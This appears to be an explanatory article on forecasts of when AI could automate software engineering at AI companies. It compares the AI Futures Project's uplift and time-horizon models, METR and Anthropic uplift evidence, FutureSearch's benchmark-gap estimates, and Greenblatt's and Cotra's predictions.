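The same researchers gave very different dates for whole jobs. In 2016 they expected AI to take roughly 80 to 125 years to automate the work of an AI researcher, depending on where the respondents had studied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a later survey with 2,778 respondents, reports an even chance that machines will do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. It puts the even chance that they will be able to do every *occupation* at 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. When the researchers named a job that AI would automate last, they chose computing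 and mathematics more often than any other field.

That survey also covered harder milestones. The researchers gave AI an even chance of being able, by 2028, to build a website that takes payments from a specification alone, without further help. They expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics within 27 years, and OpenAI's algorithm for linear programming arguably met that milestone after three.

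### Superhuman coder and Automated Coder

More recent forecasters ask when AI could replace the engineers at a leading AI company. They think this matters more than other programming work because AI that writes AI software could speed up its own development. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that when they began writing, its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gave the event an even chance.

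The scenario's key event is the arrival of a "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) counts a company as having one when it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 engineers would need to be able to run 6,000 agents, each taking an hour to do a job that takes the best engineer 30 hours. The definition covers writing the code for an experiment, but not deciding which experiment to run.

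The project now uses a slightly easier milestone, the Automated Coder. A company has one when it would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Suppose a company produces 100 units of software a month with both. It would produce 5 without the AI and 30 without the engineers. It would choose to keep the AI, so it has an Automated Coder, even though its engineers more than triple its output.

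Neither definition requires code that people can read, though unreadable code would have failed under the 2016 wording. Such code could even bring the Automated Coder closer, because engineers who couldn't follow what the agents wrote would contribute less, and the company would lose less by dismissing them.

The Automated Coder is also hard to observe, because no company is likely to give up its engineers or its AI to find out which it would miss more. Outsiders will have to rely on estimates. The definition covers only AI companies, so an AI could meet it and still make mistakes in other organizations' software, such as deleting the pager numbers that the hospital keeps in the fax field.

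### A model based on coding uplift

The project's first model of the Automated Coder, from December 2025, extended the trend in METR's time horizons. But nobody knows how long a horizon an AI needs before it can replace a team of engineers. Jurkovic had guessed that the superhuman coder would need a horizon of six weeks, while Lifland had guessed ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

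In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. An uplift of 1× means that AI doesn't help at all. The method therefore subtracts one, which leaves the extra speed that AI adds, and assumes that this extra speed doubles at regular intervals:

uplift after *t* months = 1 + (*u* − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *u* is the present uplift and *d* is the doubling time in months. The time until the uplift reaches some target *U* is then

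*t* = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2×, an uplift of 20× for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the extra speed (the uplift minus one). The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That would put the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

The table starts from August 2026 and keeps the target at 20×.

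| Present uplift | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 | spring 2028 |
| 1.2× | 5 months | 6.6 | 33 | spring 2029 |
| 1.04× | 5 months | 8.9 | 44 | spring 2030 |
| 4× | 5 months | 2.7 | 13 | autumn 2027 |
| 2× | 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | late 2027 |

If the present uplift is only 1.2×, the date is a year later. This change is small, given how much people disagree about how useful AI is today, because the calculation assumes steady doubling. Raising the target to 32×, where the project's full model typically puts the Automated Coder, would add less than four months. The full model also lets the doubling time shorten as AI takes over more of the tasks.

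A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that no amount of uplift shows that AI can work without people. In the example above, the company has an uplift of 20× because it produces 100 units with AI and 5 without. If its agents produced nothing unless an engineer directed them, the uplift would be the same, but the company would still need its engineers. Kokotajlo's 20× is therefore a guess about how independent the agents will be by then, and a trend in uplift can't confirm it.

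### How much AI speeds programmers up

The evidence for today's uplift comes from controlled trials, which seem to underestimate it, and staff surveys, which probably overestimate it.

In METR's first trial in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of about 0.84×, but afterwards believed AI had cut their time by 20%. A later METR trial found uplifts of 1.04× to 1.2×. METR thinks these figures are too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part, presumably since they would have had to do some of the work without it. Kokotajlo treats 1.04× as roughly a lower limit.

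When Anthropic surveyed its own staff in September 2025, a group chosen from the heaviest users of Claude Code reported a median speedup of 1.25×. In April 2026, the average answer was 4×. The extra speed had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, or about 3.6 doublings in seven months. The project lengthened the doubling time from about two months to 3.5 months because the April model was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend.

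Kokotajlo accepts that the staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this would distort the doubling time only if the bias had grown. If they always report three times the true extra speed, for example, the true extra speed has still grown twelvefold. This is correct for that kind of bias, but the growth rate depends heavily on the first figure, which is small. If the true uplift in September was 1.5×, the extra speed grew only sixfold. The two surveys also used different groups and different kinds of average. METR's developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, equivalent to an uplift of 1.25×, when it had slowed them down.

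Kokotajlo allows for some of this in his figure of five months. He chose a longer period than the surveys imply partly because he respects the views of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who both think that uplift is growing more slowly. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, privately estimated an uplift of 1.7× for AI research work overall.

### Dates that moved both ways

The project's forecasts have moved later and then earlier. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. By December, his median for the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, was early 2032, and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. The team had also found a coding error in its original model that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way and made one of Lifland's results about nine months too early. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded to news reports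 about the change with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which sets out how their views had shifted over time.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast up to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his up to mid-2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), time horizons were growing faster than the team had assumed. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

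In August the team also compared three methods, based on uplift, time horizons and the revenue of AI companies. All three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the numbers for all three, and they concede that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fit their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing numbers for the full one.

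The team also compares its original scenario, *AI 2027*, with actual progress, which has been about 70% to 90% as fast. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

All these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. They are medians of wide ranges. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, puts the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

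### Why FutureSearch expected a longer wait

In April 2025, three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive. Their median was 2033, compared with 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland. FutureSearch (2025) later said its forecasters had predicted a wait about three times as long as the others had.

The forecasters' reasons are clearest in their method based on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. They assumed that AI would first match the best humans on RE-Bench, then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to close each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work.

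| Gap | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 16 | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests | 3 | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6 | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5.5 | 14.7 |

These medians add up to about 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch was the most optimistic about longer tasks. It disagreed most with the others about vague instructions without tests, which is largely a problem of task fit.

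Newer results are mixed. Claude Fable 5 did about as well as senior engineers on Every's vague rewrite request, but in October 2026 the best model still earned less than half the marks on FrontierCode 2.0.

### Tasks that AI can check for itself

Greenblatt attributes this mixed picture to differences in how easily an AI can check its own work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) covers software engineering tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, such as copying what an existing program does. On these tasks, an agent can write its own tests and use them to keep improving its program. It will make mistakes and bad decisions, but it can notice and fix most of them.

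Greenblatt estimated that the 50% time horizon on such tasks in March 2026 was already between a month and several years. That was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while Greenblatt had expected it to be only about four times as long. Greenblatt forecast that the horizon would reach years or decades by the end of 2026, but would still be only hours or days at a 90% success rate.

AI does much worse when it can't easily check its own work, even if its developers can check the results during training. Greenblatt thinks this difference is larger than the one between tasks that only developers can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If so, a forecaster who extends the trend from tasks that AI can easily check will be far too optimistic about other tasks.

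Greenblatt also gave agents two projects that would each take people between three and 30 years of work. The agents completed what looked like three to 12 months' worth. In one project, they came close to matching a commercial product in some respects, and may have beaten it. But the code was poor, and the agents tended to stop before attempting serious improvements. Greenblatt had to remind them to tidy up, although this was already in their instructions. Their main weakness was judgment, which Greenblatt thinks is improving more slowly than other abilities.

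Most AI research isn't easy to check, because experiments can be expensive and someone has to interpret them. Greenblatt's forecast for it is therefore more cautious. Greenblatt gives about a 30% chance that by the end of 2028, a leading AI company would be better off losing everyone who programs or does AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. The median date for this is early 2031. For a stricter milestone, at which losing all those people would slow the work by only about 5%, the chance by the end of 2028 is about 26%.

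### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, expects a similar milestone in early 2030, according to Redwood Research. In January 2026, Cotra also chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each harder one. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives the forecasts' scores as of August 13.

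AI was well ahead of the predictions in mathematics, somewhat ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on schedule in making videos and organizing events. Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. A separate forecast of software time horizons looked too low by early March.

Progress was slower on the harder tasks. AI could probably make a simple story game from one paragraph of instructions, but not a text adventure with ten hours of good play. It was nowhere near able to organize a wedding for 100 guests, which Cotra attributes to poor reliability and judgment. Cotra also warns that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify are easier for AI than most work, and did not automatically make the longer-term forecasts earlier.

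METR's November update came after all these forecasts. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, shorter than the four months Kokotajlo assumed in April and the four and a half Lifland assumed, so the time-horizon method would now give an earlier date for the Automated Coder. But because METR's standard tasks are easy to check, the faster trend is weaker evidence about the gap that worried FutureSearch most.
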